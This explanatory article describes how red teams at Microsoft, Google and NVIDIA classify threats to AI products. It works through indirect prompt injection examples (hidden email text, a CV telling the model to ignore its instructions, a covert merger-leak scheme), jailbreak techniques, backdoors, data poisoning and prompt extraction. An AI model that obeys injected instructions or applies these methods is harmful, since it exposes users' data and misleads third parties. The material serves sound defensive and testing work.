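# How Red Teams Categorise Threats to the Safety, Security and Fairness of AI Products

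## What does an AI product red team protect, and from what?

A red team tests a system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into trouble, to find problems before real people do. Companies that sell AI products, such as chatbots, coding tools and assistants that read and answer email, use red teams to learn how a product could fail the people who rely on it. The team has to decide what counts as a failure and whose loss matters, and the answers depend a good deal on where in the company it sits.

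### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to a tabletop war game of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) dates the term to the American military of the early 1960s, when simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, cast the Soviet Union as the red side. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators imitate attackers against classified systems in that decade, and "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations in the 1990s.

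In Help Net Security's *Google’s AI Red Team*, Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, says an exercise begins by writing down the attacker's identity, abilities and goals. The team then looks for a series of steps the attacker could take to achieve those goals. Fabian and Crisp reserve the term "red teaming" for these end-to-end simulations, and call the search for single prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing". Other companies use "red teaming" more broadly. At Microsoft, for example, AI red teaming also covers the search for stereotyping and harmful content.

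Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound, changed the work in at least two ways. First, a conventional exploit gives the same result every time, but a generative model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next attempt, so testers have to repeat their tests. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, liken attacks on AI to social engineering, which means talking a person into a mistake. Second, a failure no longer needs an attacker. When Microsoft's team tested the new Bing, the company's 2023 search chatbot, it examined what harmful content regular users might trigger as well as what an adversary could extract.

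Bing also shows the difference between a model and a product. The model was GPT-4, a trained network that turns input into output, and the product was the whole search service built around it, including its instructions, filters and connections to other software. Microsoft tested both. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that the same model could help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and that the second use carries far more risk. They also describe a video-processing product that attackers could get into through an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video component. No test of the model would have found this flaw. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act.

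### Three teams with roots in security

"Security-aligned" describes a red team that belongs to a company's information-security organisation or uses its methods.

Microsoft's AI Red Team dates from 2018 and grew out of the company's existing red-team work. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it first focused on conventional security holes and on evasion attacks against classical machine-learning models, which classify or predict. An evasion attack alters an input so that the model misreads it. Around the same time, another group of Microsoft researchers was studying whether generative systems could harm people even when nobody attacked them. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* reports that the groups joined forces and took on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations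 on over 100 products, and harmful content took up a growing part of the work.

The chip maker NVIDIA says its AI red team works "under the banner of information security". The team combines data scientists with offensive security professionals, whose job is to break into systems. But its remit also includes what the company calls harm and abuse. Many security practitioners find these scenarios unfamiliar, and NVIDIA says it hopes technical staff will start to think about them.

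Google instead keeps its AI Red Team separate from its traditional red team, though Fabian led both when he gave his interview. He said the teams are separate because it is hard to find people who can both hack into a network and poison a model, but a company can pair people who do one or the other. In his made-up example, the traditional team compromises an employee's account, and the AI team uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model.

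Google has a separate team for content testing. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists a Content Adversarial Red Team, which had completed over 150 exercises, alongside the security-focused AI Red Team. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives a figure of over 350 exercises for 2025 alone. These are the company's own counts and give little indication of how deep each exercise went, but content testing on that scale is clearly a substantial activity.

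NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes two kinds of red teaming for large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. Security red teaming tests whether a model, or the system containing it, withstands attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning attacks that expose secrets, alter data or take down the service. People with a security background judge the findings. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can manipulate the model into producing output, such as bigotry or instructions for a crime, that breaks an explicit or implicit contract about its behaviour. Ethicists, lawyers or other domain experts judge those findings. With an email assistant, security testing would check who else can read the mailbox through it, and content-based testing would check whether it will draft a threatening letter, so a team that did only one would miss the other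 problem. Both kinds are defined by somebody trying to make the system fail, so a harmful mistake that nobody provoked fits neither very well.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming belongs with security. They reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that are routine in security work. The researchers argue that attackers ignore the boundary between the two fields and exploit the weakest part of a system. They also present the opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity habits would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field.

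Sinha and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about attacks, and the FFmpeg case is the sort of thing they have in mind. Their argument is weaker where there is no attacker. They concede that traditional cyber red teaming focuses mainly on harm to organisations, whereas AI can also damage a user's mental health, for example, and they advise teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists for such risks. A security-aligned team therefore starts with strong methods but a rather narrow view of who can be harmed.

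### Three promises, and to whom

An email assistant might summarise a mailbox, draft replies and, with permission, send them. The company that sells it promises, explicitly or implicitly, that it is secure, safe and fair. Each of these properties is an objective that can fail in its own way.

The security promise is that nobody can use the product to steal, alter or block access to what belongs to the customer. Bullwinkel and colleagues imagine a scammer who sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. If the user clicks the link, it may install malware or steal data.

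Safety means that the product will not injure people through what it says or does. Suppose a pharmacist writes to the user about a prescription, and the assistant's summary doubles the dose, even though nobody has attacked the product. Microsoft's team describes safety more narrowly, in terms of illegal and harmful content such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, but the doubled dose is also a safety failure because it could injure the user.

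A fair product does not treat people worse because of who they are. If a recruiter asks the assistant to rank job applications, and it puts equally good candidates lower when their names sound foreign, it is being unfair. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify bias as a safety issue, but treating it separately is useful in practice because any single ranking may look reasonable, and the bias shows only when someone compares many rankings.

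The recruiter's case also raises the question of who the broken promise was made to. The customers are the organisation that buys the assistant and the person who uses it. Applicants are third parties, people the product affects although they do not use it. The applicant loses an interview, but the employer and the recruiter may not notice anything wrong because they still get a tidy shortlist.

Other events harm different parties. NVIDIA counts promises made on behalf of the model's owner among unwanted outputs. An assistant that offers a complaining client an unauthorised refund pleases the client but costs the owner money. Fabian and Crisp describe an autocomplete feature whose model learned from a collection of real emails. When someone starts typing a sentence about why John Doe has been missing a lot of work, the model fills in that he was interviewing for a new job. The user loses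 nothing, but John Doe is harmed because his secret is revealed. A team that considers only what the company or the user could lose could overlook him.

### Words for what goes wrong

The scammer's email supplies most of the remaining vocabulary. A threat is a possible course of events, with or without an attacker, that would make the product fail an objective; here, a stranger's message steers the assistant and the user follows the link. The weakness is the flaw in the product that lets the threat come true. In this case, language models often struggle to tell their instructions from the text they are processing. The impact is the damage that follows, such as stolen data. (Microsoft's scheme for describing a failure records the system, the actor and the method of attack as well.)

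Security people call the scammer's trick indirect prompt injection, and Microsoft calls it cross-prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In a jailbreak, the user's own input gets the model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. An employee who coaxes the assistant into writing a convincing phishing letter has jailbroken it, and the harm falls on the people who receive the letter rather than on him.

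A failure mode is a recurring way a system goes wrong, named so that testers can look for it in other systems. Fabian and Crisp give a second example from email, a filter that asks a language model whether a message is phishing. The phisher adds white text on a white background, telling the model to classify the message as legitimate. The impact differs from that of the scammer's link, because the filter lets a phishing message through but leaks nothing. The failure mode is the same, and a team that has a name for it knows to test for it in every product that reads text from strangers.

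The harm an injected instruction can do depends on what the product can do. An assistant that only summarises can mislead its reader. Once it can send mail, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, and the hidden text may get it to forward the mailbox without anyone clicking on anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that agents increase both the number of openings for attack and the impact of each.

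### Why a team sorts threats

Even this one assistant faces more threats than anyone could list from memory. A threat space is the whole set of threats to one objective or one kind of product, described along chosen dimensions. The term has no standard definition, and writers also use "threat landscape" and "risk landscape" in much the same loose sense.

A typology sorts failures by combining a few dimensions. For example, one could combine who triggers the failure (a hostile outsider, a hostile user or an innocent user) with which promise is broken (safety, security or fairness), giving nine categories. The scammer's link would fall under hostile outsider and security, and the doubled dose under innocent user and safety. Strictly speaking, a taxonomy is a tree, with smaller classes inside larger ones, but many published typologies are also called taxonomies.

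The first use of such a grid is to plan coverage. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent, although a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it by accident. A team using the grid can see before launch that it has tested nothing in three of the nine boxes. Google similarly uses its own risk taxonomy to work out which risks matter for a given launch.

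Categories also help to assign experts. NVIDIA wants a framework in which "there is a place for everything to go", so that offensive security staff can handle technical vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers can handle attacks on models, and responsible-AI teams can handle harm and abuse. The company prefers to put all three groups on the same or adjacent teams. Without shared categories, findings are hard to compare, since two teams may file the same fault under different names. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of AI red teaming, or on the criteria for judging it. Bullwinkel and colleagues want more standardisation but acknowledge that individual frameworks are often too restrictive.

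Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note in *Organization Matters* that taxonomies and threat models guide which harms a red team looks for and which groups of users it considers. Testers are likely to miss whatever the categories leave out. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users tended to go unnoticed until after release. The sample is small, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience of red teaming, but the finding is plausible because a team is unlikely to have a category for a harm that none of its members would recognise.

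Microsoft gives a related reason for seeking outside help. In July 2026 it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), with unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft explains in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that many of the highest-risk failures call for specialist knowledge, several languages or an understanding of a region, and that no single internal team can supply all of these. It says this even though its own red team already spoke 17 languages, according to Ray's account of July 2024. Its published tests give the concern some support but don't settle it. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals learned in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training data.

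The sums that recipients have published are modest. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports $25,000 for a laboratory at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. The money comes with no deliverables, so the laboratories don't have to run tests for Microsoft. Direct help with coverage would have to come from the other part of the alliance, a network of outside specialists who can join red-team operations when Microsoft's own staff lack the language skills or subject expertise.

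## How does a red team break a possible failure into parts?

Knowing who triggers a failure and which promise it breaks helps a red team plan coverage, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. A stolen password and a hidden instruction can both expose the same mailbox to a stranger, but they need different fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe failures in more detail with a "threat model ontology". An ontology lists the kinds of thing that make up a subject and how they relate to each other. The five main parts of this one are System, Actor, TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), Weakness and Impact.

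### One email in five parts

The researchers' own example is the scammer who emails hidden text to someone with an AI assistant.

The System is the whole model or application under test. Here that means the language model, the instructions its maker gave it, its connection to the mailbox, and the screen where the summary appears. The Actor is the person the red team imitates, in this case the scammer.

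TTPs describe how the attack works at three levels of detail. A tactic is a high-level stage, such as reconnaissance or gaining access to the model. A technique is the method the attacker uses at that stage, and a procedure is the set of steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. The scammer's technique is indirect prompt injection. The procedure would record where the text sat in the message and what the user then asked the assistant to do. It should probably also record the number of attempts, since results vary. Where possible, the team matches the tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK lists what attackers do to computer systems in general, and ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI.

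The Weakness is the model's trouble telling instructions from data, and the Impact is whatever the malicious link does once the user clicks it.

The paper's diagram adds Mitigation, the repair for a Weakness. The red team only identifies the problem, and the product team has the staff and money to fix it. One Weakness may need several repairs. The assistant's developers might mark mail from strangers as untrusted and stop the assistant from displaying links from it, because neither measure is certain to work alone.

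The team developed the ontology from its operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%. A plugin is an add-on that connects a model to another service, and copilot is Microsoft's name for its assistants. So about three quarters of the products were models inside larger software, which helps to explain why "System" in the ontology refers to the whole product.

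The team has a lot of experience, but nearly all of it is not public. In the conference talk *AIRT Wrapped*, Bryan (2024), one of the team's leads, mentions hundreds of findings in a single year, while the paper works through five case studies. Outsiders can check whether the ontology fits those five but have to take Microsoft's word for the rest.

### Several weaknesses, and sometimes no attacker

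The links between the parts are many-to-many. One attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and create several impacts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that combined three weaknesses. The team first learned which internal functions the product used by writing prompts in languages for which the model had little training data. It then used an indirect injection to get the product to write a script that called those functions. Finally, it ran the script and extracted private user data. The leaked function names would look harmless if reported alone. If the report form had room for only one weakness, the team would have had to choose between the leaked names, the injection and the unguarded script, and engineers might never have learned about the other two.

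Bullwinkel and colleagues also chose not to assume harmful intent, so the Actor can be an ordinary chatbot user who runs into a failure by accident. A red team can therefore record the assistant that doubles a prescribed dose in the same format as the scammer's link, which makes the two easier to compare when deciding which to fix first.

The vocabulary still comes from security. In the diagram, the box that joins the Actor to the Weakness is labelled "Attack". In its summary of the paper, Microsoft says in a single sentence that the ontology models the main components of a cyberattack and that the actors may be benign. An innocent user has no tactics to record, but the procedure is still useful because somebody has to be able to reproduce the doubled dose from the pharmacist's message and the user's request. The ontology can therefore describe accidents, but somewhat awkwardly, and a tester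 with a half-empty form may wonder whether an accident counts.

### Changing one part at a time

The ontology is most useful when a tester takes one known threat and varies it.

Suppose the Actor is an honest colleague who writes, "Disregard my last email and just read the attachment." If the assistant takes this as an order to itself, it may leave the last email out of its summary, and the user may miss something important. The Weakness is the same one the scammer exploited, but a filter for malicious text would find nothing because there is no attack.

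The same scammer could try to steal data through a different Weakness. The assistant might open attachments with an outdated component that has a known security flaw, much like the one in Microsoft's video-processing product. The scammer would then need a doctored file rather than hidden text, so the technique changes along with the Weakness. The repair changes too, because a software update would fix the flaw, but no update reliably trains a language model to follow only legitimate instructions.

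Bryan describes an attack that keeps the hidden text but changes the Impact. The attacker wants to know whether two companies plan to merge. In his email's hidden text, he instructs the assistant to search the mailbox for the merger and, if it finds any mention of one, to put a particular spelling mistake into the replies it drafts. The user asks for a summary and a reply, overlooks the mistake and sends the message, which gives the attacker inside information. No file has left the company and the user pressed "send" himself, so a team that thought of data theft only as documents leaving the company would probably miss this attack.

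The System can also change. A consumer's mailbox is unlikely to contain news of a merger, but it may contain letters from a doctor. Microsoft says that enterprise and consumer users face different risks and that each needs its own approach to testing.

### Counting the possibilities

An ontology lists the parts of a threat but not the possible entries for each part. A team builds a typology by listing those entries and combining them.

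If the System is the email assistant, the actor could be a stranger who sends mail, a dishonest employee who uses the assistant, or an honest one. The weakness could be that the model mistakes text for instructions, gets details wrong, or can open mailboxes that the user has no right to see. The impact could be that private mail reaches the wrong person, the user acts on a false summary, the assistant sends mail that nobody approved, or job applicants get an unfair ranking. Three actors, three weaknesses and four impacts make 36 combinations, not counting the different techniques.

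Facts about the product rule out many of the 36 cells. If this version can't send mail, that removes nine cells and leaves 27. If the buyer doesn't use it for recruitment, that removes another nine and leaves 18. If it reads only internal mail, the stranger can't reach it, which removes six more. Some of the remaining 12 are far-fetched. For example, it is hard to see how a model that muddles dates would leak private mail as a result.

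Bullwinkel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models. Larger models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. A smaller model may not understand the encoding at all, so the team calls it "capability constrained" and says that testing it for such attacks would probably waste time. It may also know too little about chemical or biological weapons to need testing for that danger. The team found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

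Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is a questionnaire that applies a similar idea. Organisations answer questions such as whether they build or deploy agents that take actions for users, then receive a report listing the risks relevant to them.

The lack of a "send" function is a better reason for crossing out a cell than "nobody will use it for recruitment". The second is a prediction about people, and a busy manager with 200 applications may prove it wrong in the first week. If the next version can send mail, six of the crossed-out cells become relevant again, and a team that has thrown away its old grid may not notice.

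### Starting from the damage

Impact comes last in the ontology, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there, which they say is more likely to produce findings tied to real-world risks than starting from attack strategies. The team considers what the system can do and where people will use it, decides what damage would matter, and then works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it.

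A tester of an email assistant can start from a possible failure, such as "private mail reaches the wrong person", and list the ways it could happen. A stranger could hide text in an email. An employee could ask the assistant about a colleague's mailbox. An honest user could send a draft without noticing that the assistant has quoted a confidential conversation in it. A list of jailbreaks would not include the last two. If the tester instead started with a popular jailbreak and got the assistant to write a rude poem, it would be hard to say who was worse off.

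Google's team often works in the other direction. Fabian and Crisp say that one of its key responsibilities is to adapt published attacks to real products and learn what impact they have. The team has to try these attacks to find out, because some that work in a laboratory fail against a deployed system, while others that seem mild against an isolated model can be catastrophic in a product with access to sensitive data.

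A team that works backwards also can't start from an impact nobody has thought of. The abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a talk by Microsoft's red team at BlueHat India (2024), gives an example. GPT-4o could handle audio and video, so the team had to assess whether it could have a romantic relationship with a user. People used to thinking about stolen data could easily have left that impact off a list written for text chatbots.

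Bullwinkel and colleagues say new capabilities may bring harms that researchers don't fully understand, and that standard safety benchmarks are of little help because they measure harms people already know about. Their team therefore explores unfamiliar uses and helps define new categories of harm. For example, it began to think about automated scams because newer models might be more persuasive.

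Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that Microsoft doesn't want to steer the research it supports with gifts to university laboratories towards predetermined outcomes. That research may therefore turn up other impacts. A red team can do something similar more cheaply by setting aside some time to explore each new capability without a list of impacts.

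### Sorting by technique

Fabian and Crisp list six types of attack that they consider most relevant and realistic:

- Prompt attacks put instructions for the model into untrusted input.
- Training data extraction recovers text that the model memorised.
- Backdooring changes the model so that a trigger word, for example, produces an output the attacker has chosen. It can also hide malicious code in the model's file.
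- Adversarial examples are inputs that lead a model to a wrong and highly unexpected result, such as a picture of a dog that it recognises as a cat.
- Data poisoning tampers with what the model learns from.
- Exfiltration steals the model itself.

This taxonomy is mainly a list of techniques, and it illustrates each type with at least one short story describing an attack and its impact. In one story, a student gets access to a model that grades essays and retrains it to give top marks to any essay containing the word "Serendipity", which is a backdoor. In another, an attacker inserts the same word into the best essays in the training data, which is data poisoning. The distinction helps engineers, because they would protect the model in the first case and the data in the second. Its weakness is that it separates two attacks that lead to the same failure for the school, where a student gets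 a mark he didn't earn.

The same type of attack can also have very different impacts, so a red team can learn little about severity from the type alone. One adversarial example gets a man's photograph into an online gallery of celebrities, and another gets banned pictures past a social network's safety filter. Fabian and Crisp say that the impact of adversarial examples can range from negligible to critical, depending entirely on how people use the model.

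Exfiltration doesn't really fit a list of techniques, because it is a result. A thief can copy the model's file, trick an engineer to get into the company's network, or ask the model enough questions to train an imitation on the answers. All six types also need an attacker, because the team's mission is to simulate threat actors, so the list doesn't cover failures without one, such as the doubled dose.

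In a later paper on its Secure AI Framework, Google (2025) also arranges risks on a map of an AI system's architecture, to show where in the system a problem belongs.

### Sorting by damage to the company

NVIDIA's framework starts from the concerns of management and divides risk into three classes. Technical risk is the risk that a vulnerability or shortcoming compromises a system or process. Reputational risk is the risk that a model's behaviour reflects poorly on the organisation. Compliance risk is the risk that the system breaks rules, which can bring fines or make the company less competitive. NVIDIA compares the classes to coloured lenses on a light because each gives a different view of the same system. One event can involve several classes. For example, a technical flaw may lead to a breach, which damages the company's reputation and may require it to notify people or pay a fine.

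NVIDIA considers these three risks at each of eight stages of a model's life, from the first discussions, through data collection and training, to its retirement, which makes 24 combinations. The stages are an advantage over Microsoft's five parts, which describe an event but not when its cause entered the product. In one of NVIDIA's practice scenarios, a company has downloaded personal information as part of a dataset and trained several models on it, and a customer is now asking questions. The problem began during data collection but was discovered much later, and retraining one model would not fix the others.

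The reputational class is harder to defend as a protection for customers, because it works only when somebody notices the harm and blames the company. If a patient takes a double dose and the newspapers report it, the company has a strong reason to act. But the applicant with the foreign-sounding name never learns why he didn't get an interview, so the company's reputation doesn't suffer. The class also covers failures that may embarrass the company without harming any customer, such as an assistant writing a limerick that mocks its own maker.

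NVIDIA has other ways to catch the applicant's case. Compliance risk covers it where the law forbids discrimination and is enforced. The company's testing method also has a phase for harm and abuse, which includes intentional and unintentional bias, and another of its practice scenarios involves a model that performs worse in certain regions. NVIDIA's testers therefore have reason to look for unfair treatment, but when they report it to managers, the managers' three classes reduce it to a question of embarrassment or fines.

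*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope et al., 2025) describes a separate NVIDIA framework in terms of potential harms. That framework covers the most advanced models, which NVIDIA was not developing at the time, so it is of little use for an ordinary email assistant. A simpler remedy would be to ask who would be worse off from each reputational risk if no journalist ever found out. If the answer is nobody, the risk is only to the company.

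Later work from the same red team focuses more on the attacker. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists a September 2025 framework, the "AI Kill Chain", for modelling attacks on AI-powered applications. In security, a kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack.

### Two classes of impact, and none for fairness

Microsoft's scheme comes closest to sorting by damage to the customer. It divides impacts into security, which includes stolen or altered data, and safety, which covers illegal and harmful content. The table applies each company's definitions to four of the failures above.

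| Failure | Microsoft: class of impact | NVIDIA: class of risk | Google: type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text leads a user to a malicious link | Security | Technical, perhaps reputational | Prompt attack |
| A competitor copies the model | Security | Technical | Exfiltration |
| A summary doubles a dose | Safety, if the class stretches that far | Reputational, if it becomes known | None |
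| Applicants with foreign-sounding names rank lower | Safety | Reputational if known, compliance if unlawful | None |

Microsoft's classes are slightly untidy, since Bullwinkel and colleagues' account of security includes both prompt injection, which is a method, and data theft, which is a result. More seriously, the ontology has a part for the person who causes the failure but none for the person who suffers it. In one case study, the team tested a model that reads both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with a crime, but often complied when the request appeared as words on an image. The entry gives the Impact as "generation of illegal content". The example image in the paper contains a request for help with identity theft, but the entry has no place for the person whose identity a criminal might steal.

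Fairness has no class of its own either. The slides for Bryan's talk list six principles that Microsoft applies to AI, with fairness separate from "privacy and security" and from "reliability and safety". The areas of impact on the next slide are model security, application security and responsible AI. In the paper, the two kinds of security become one class and responsible AI becomes safety. The team puts bias under safety, including its test of gender in generated images. This makes some sense, because a short list of classes is easy to remember and the same specialists may handle both harmful content and bias. But Microsoft's summary of the case studies does divide safety further, listing dangerous capabilities and psychosocial harms separately from responsible AI, and it doesn't list fairness separately.

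The paper includes a chart of the share of operations that tested for safety and for security in each year from 2021 to 2024. Because a test for bias counts as safety, the chart doesn't show whether the team looked for unfair treatment in most of its operations or hardly any. Defining safety in terms of harmful content can also lead testers to miss unfair treatment. An assistant that moves certain applicants down a shortlist may produce a polite, ordinary list of names, and a tester looking for harmful content would pass it.

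## Which security failures must the categories cover?

Microsoft's security class mixes methods with results. Security specialists have an older way of sorting only the results, by whether an attack breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's security red teaming tests these three properties. All three apply to generative products, but each covers more than it does for ordinary software.

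### Secrets, honest answers and a working service

An email assistant holds secrets in its model and in its context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. The model may have memorised personal details from its training data, and it is itself valuable to the company that built it. The context includes the user's mail and the system prompt, which contains the maker's standing instructions. A "confidentiality" category should record whose secret it was, because someone who reads the mail harms the customer, while someone who copies the model harms its maker.

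Integrity usually means that nobody has altered data without permission, but in a generative product it also covers the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. For example, hidden text in a supplier's message could make the assistant leave a rival's cheaper offer out of a summary. The user could then make a bad purchase even though every message in the mailbox is intact.

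Availability means people can use the product when they need it. An attacker can block part of the product without taking the whole service down. For example, an attacker can use hidden text to tell the model that it isn't allowed to use its search function, and the user will think the assistant is bad at finding things.

The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by whether the attacker aims to compromise availability, integrity or privacy. Privacy covers the model's secrets as well as people's. For generative AI it adds misuse, where the attacker gets around restrictions the owner placed on the system's output. Vassilev and colleagues then sort attacks by what the attacker can control. The same attack often appears under several goals because it can serve all of them.

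| Attack | What the attacker controls | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Integrity, availability, restrictions on use |
| Model poisoning | The model, before the product's maker gets it | Mainly integrity |
| Extraction of data or of the model | The questions put to the model | Confidentiality |
| Jailbreak | The questions put to the model | Restrictions on use |
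| Indirect prompt injection | Messages, documents or web pages the model reads | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Exhaustion of resources | The questions, or the material the model reads | Availability |

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks. It explicitly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause problems without an adversary, so another scheme must cover the doubled dose.

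### Attacks on what goes into the product

Developers of large models collect training data from many websites, so an attacker can poison it without breaking into the developer's own systems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, when a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses and leaves developers to download the material, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages. Attackers can also add poisoned examples later, when developers refine the model with sample answers or ratings from large numbers of people.

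An attacker who poisons a model's training data may want a backdoor, such as a phrase that works as a jailbreak for anyone who types it. Or the attacker may target one subject, so that the assistant wrongly summarises any message containing a certain phrase but handles everything else normally. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would probably never notice the attack. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning a relatively small share of the training data can be enough.

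One defence is for the dataset's publisher to provide cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes. A developer who checks them will notice if someone has replaced a page. The check can't help if the page was already malicious when the publisher made the hash, and poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a very large dataset.

Many companies that sell AI products get the model from one supplier and plugins or data from others. An attack through any of these is a supply-chain attack. Some of the risks, such as outdated components, are the same as for other software. A risk specific to AI is model poisoning, in which someone offers a model with a backdoor already in it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived further training, including safety training.

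Companies routinely scan software for known flaws. These scans can find some problems in a model's files, but they won't reliably find a backdoor that exists only in the model's learned behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues therefore advise designers to treat the model as untrusted and limit the damage its output can do. For example, if the email assistant needs the user's approval to send anything, a backdoored model can write a harmful message but can't send it on its own.

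### Getting secrets out of a model

Researchers have measured how much models memorise by planting made-up, easily recognised sequences in the training data and trying to recover them. An attacker can look for real secrets by typing the start of a passage, such as the words before somebody's phone number, and letting the model complete it. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though a model may attach an address to the wrong person. Attackers who already know more can usually extract more. In one case, researchers started with a single sentence from a *New York Times* article and got the model to produce more fragments of the article.

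The model's context can be easier to extract. In some tests on certain models, a few fixed requests, such as asking for every sentence in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts. The same approach can produce whole passages from a document that the product was only supposed to summarise. Suppose an employer puts a confidential salary file in the context of an assistant that all staff use, and tells the model to answer only general questions about it. An employee may be able to get the actual salaries just by asking for them. The employer should have kept the file out of the assistant's context whenever the user wasn't allowed to read it.

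In model extraction, an attacker sends chosen queries to learn about the model's design or its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on commercial language models that recovered one layer and some previously unknown dimensions. Such information falls far short of a complete copy, but it can make other attacks on the model easier.

Data theft and model theft are both failures of confidentiality, but they need different defences. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much an attacker can learn about any one training record, but it offers no guarantee against model extraction because it isn't designed to protect the model itself. A team that files both kinds of theft under "extraction" should at least record what the attacker obtained.

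### Exhausting a model and getting past its rules

An attacker can waste computing time by hiding a short instruction that makes the model perform a long, repetitive task before it answers. Other attacks make the model's output useless. Hidden text might make the model replace letters with similar-looking characters, so that the next program can't read an address. It might also make the model produce a marker that ends the text too early, so that the user gets an empty answer. A limit on computing time would stop the repetitive task but not the altered letters or the empty answer.

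Misuse differs from the other goals because the attacker is often a user of the product. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why hand-written jailbreaks succeed. First, a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, which a user can exploit by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of the model's training, so a model may interpret a request in code or in a less common language correctly but fail to refuse it.

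Attackers can also search for jailbreaks automatically. Some jailbreaks found this way on models anyone can download also work on commercial models whose inner workings are secret. Someone who can retrain a model, even through a service its maker provides, may be able to remove its refusals altogether.

The NIST taxonomy doesn't divide misuse by what the user wanted, because the same techniques often work for very different requests. This suits engineers who have to make jailbreaks harder. But a poem full of insults and a workable plan for a robbery both count as misuse, so a red team also needs safety categories to tell them apart.

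### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection can break confidentiality, integrity and availability, and its victims are often users who have done nothing unusual. It works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on together. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website inserts whatever a customer types in the search box into an SQL command. If the customer types part of a command instead of a product name, the database may run it and return every customer's address. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's text, so the database never treats the text as an instruction.

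In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. He had noticed that many security professionals expected them to have similar solutions. A language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query. It receives the maker's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the email as data, but the label is only more text for the model to interpret.

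His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model follows this text, the employer gets a false score and a better candidate may lose the interview.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. The stranger who emails the assistant can't open the user's mailbox, but the assistant can, so he tries to trick it into doing so. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model, and that a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without one.

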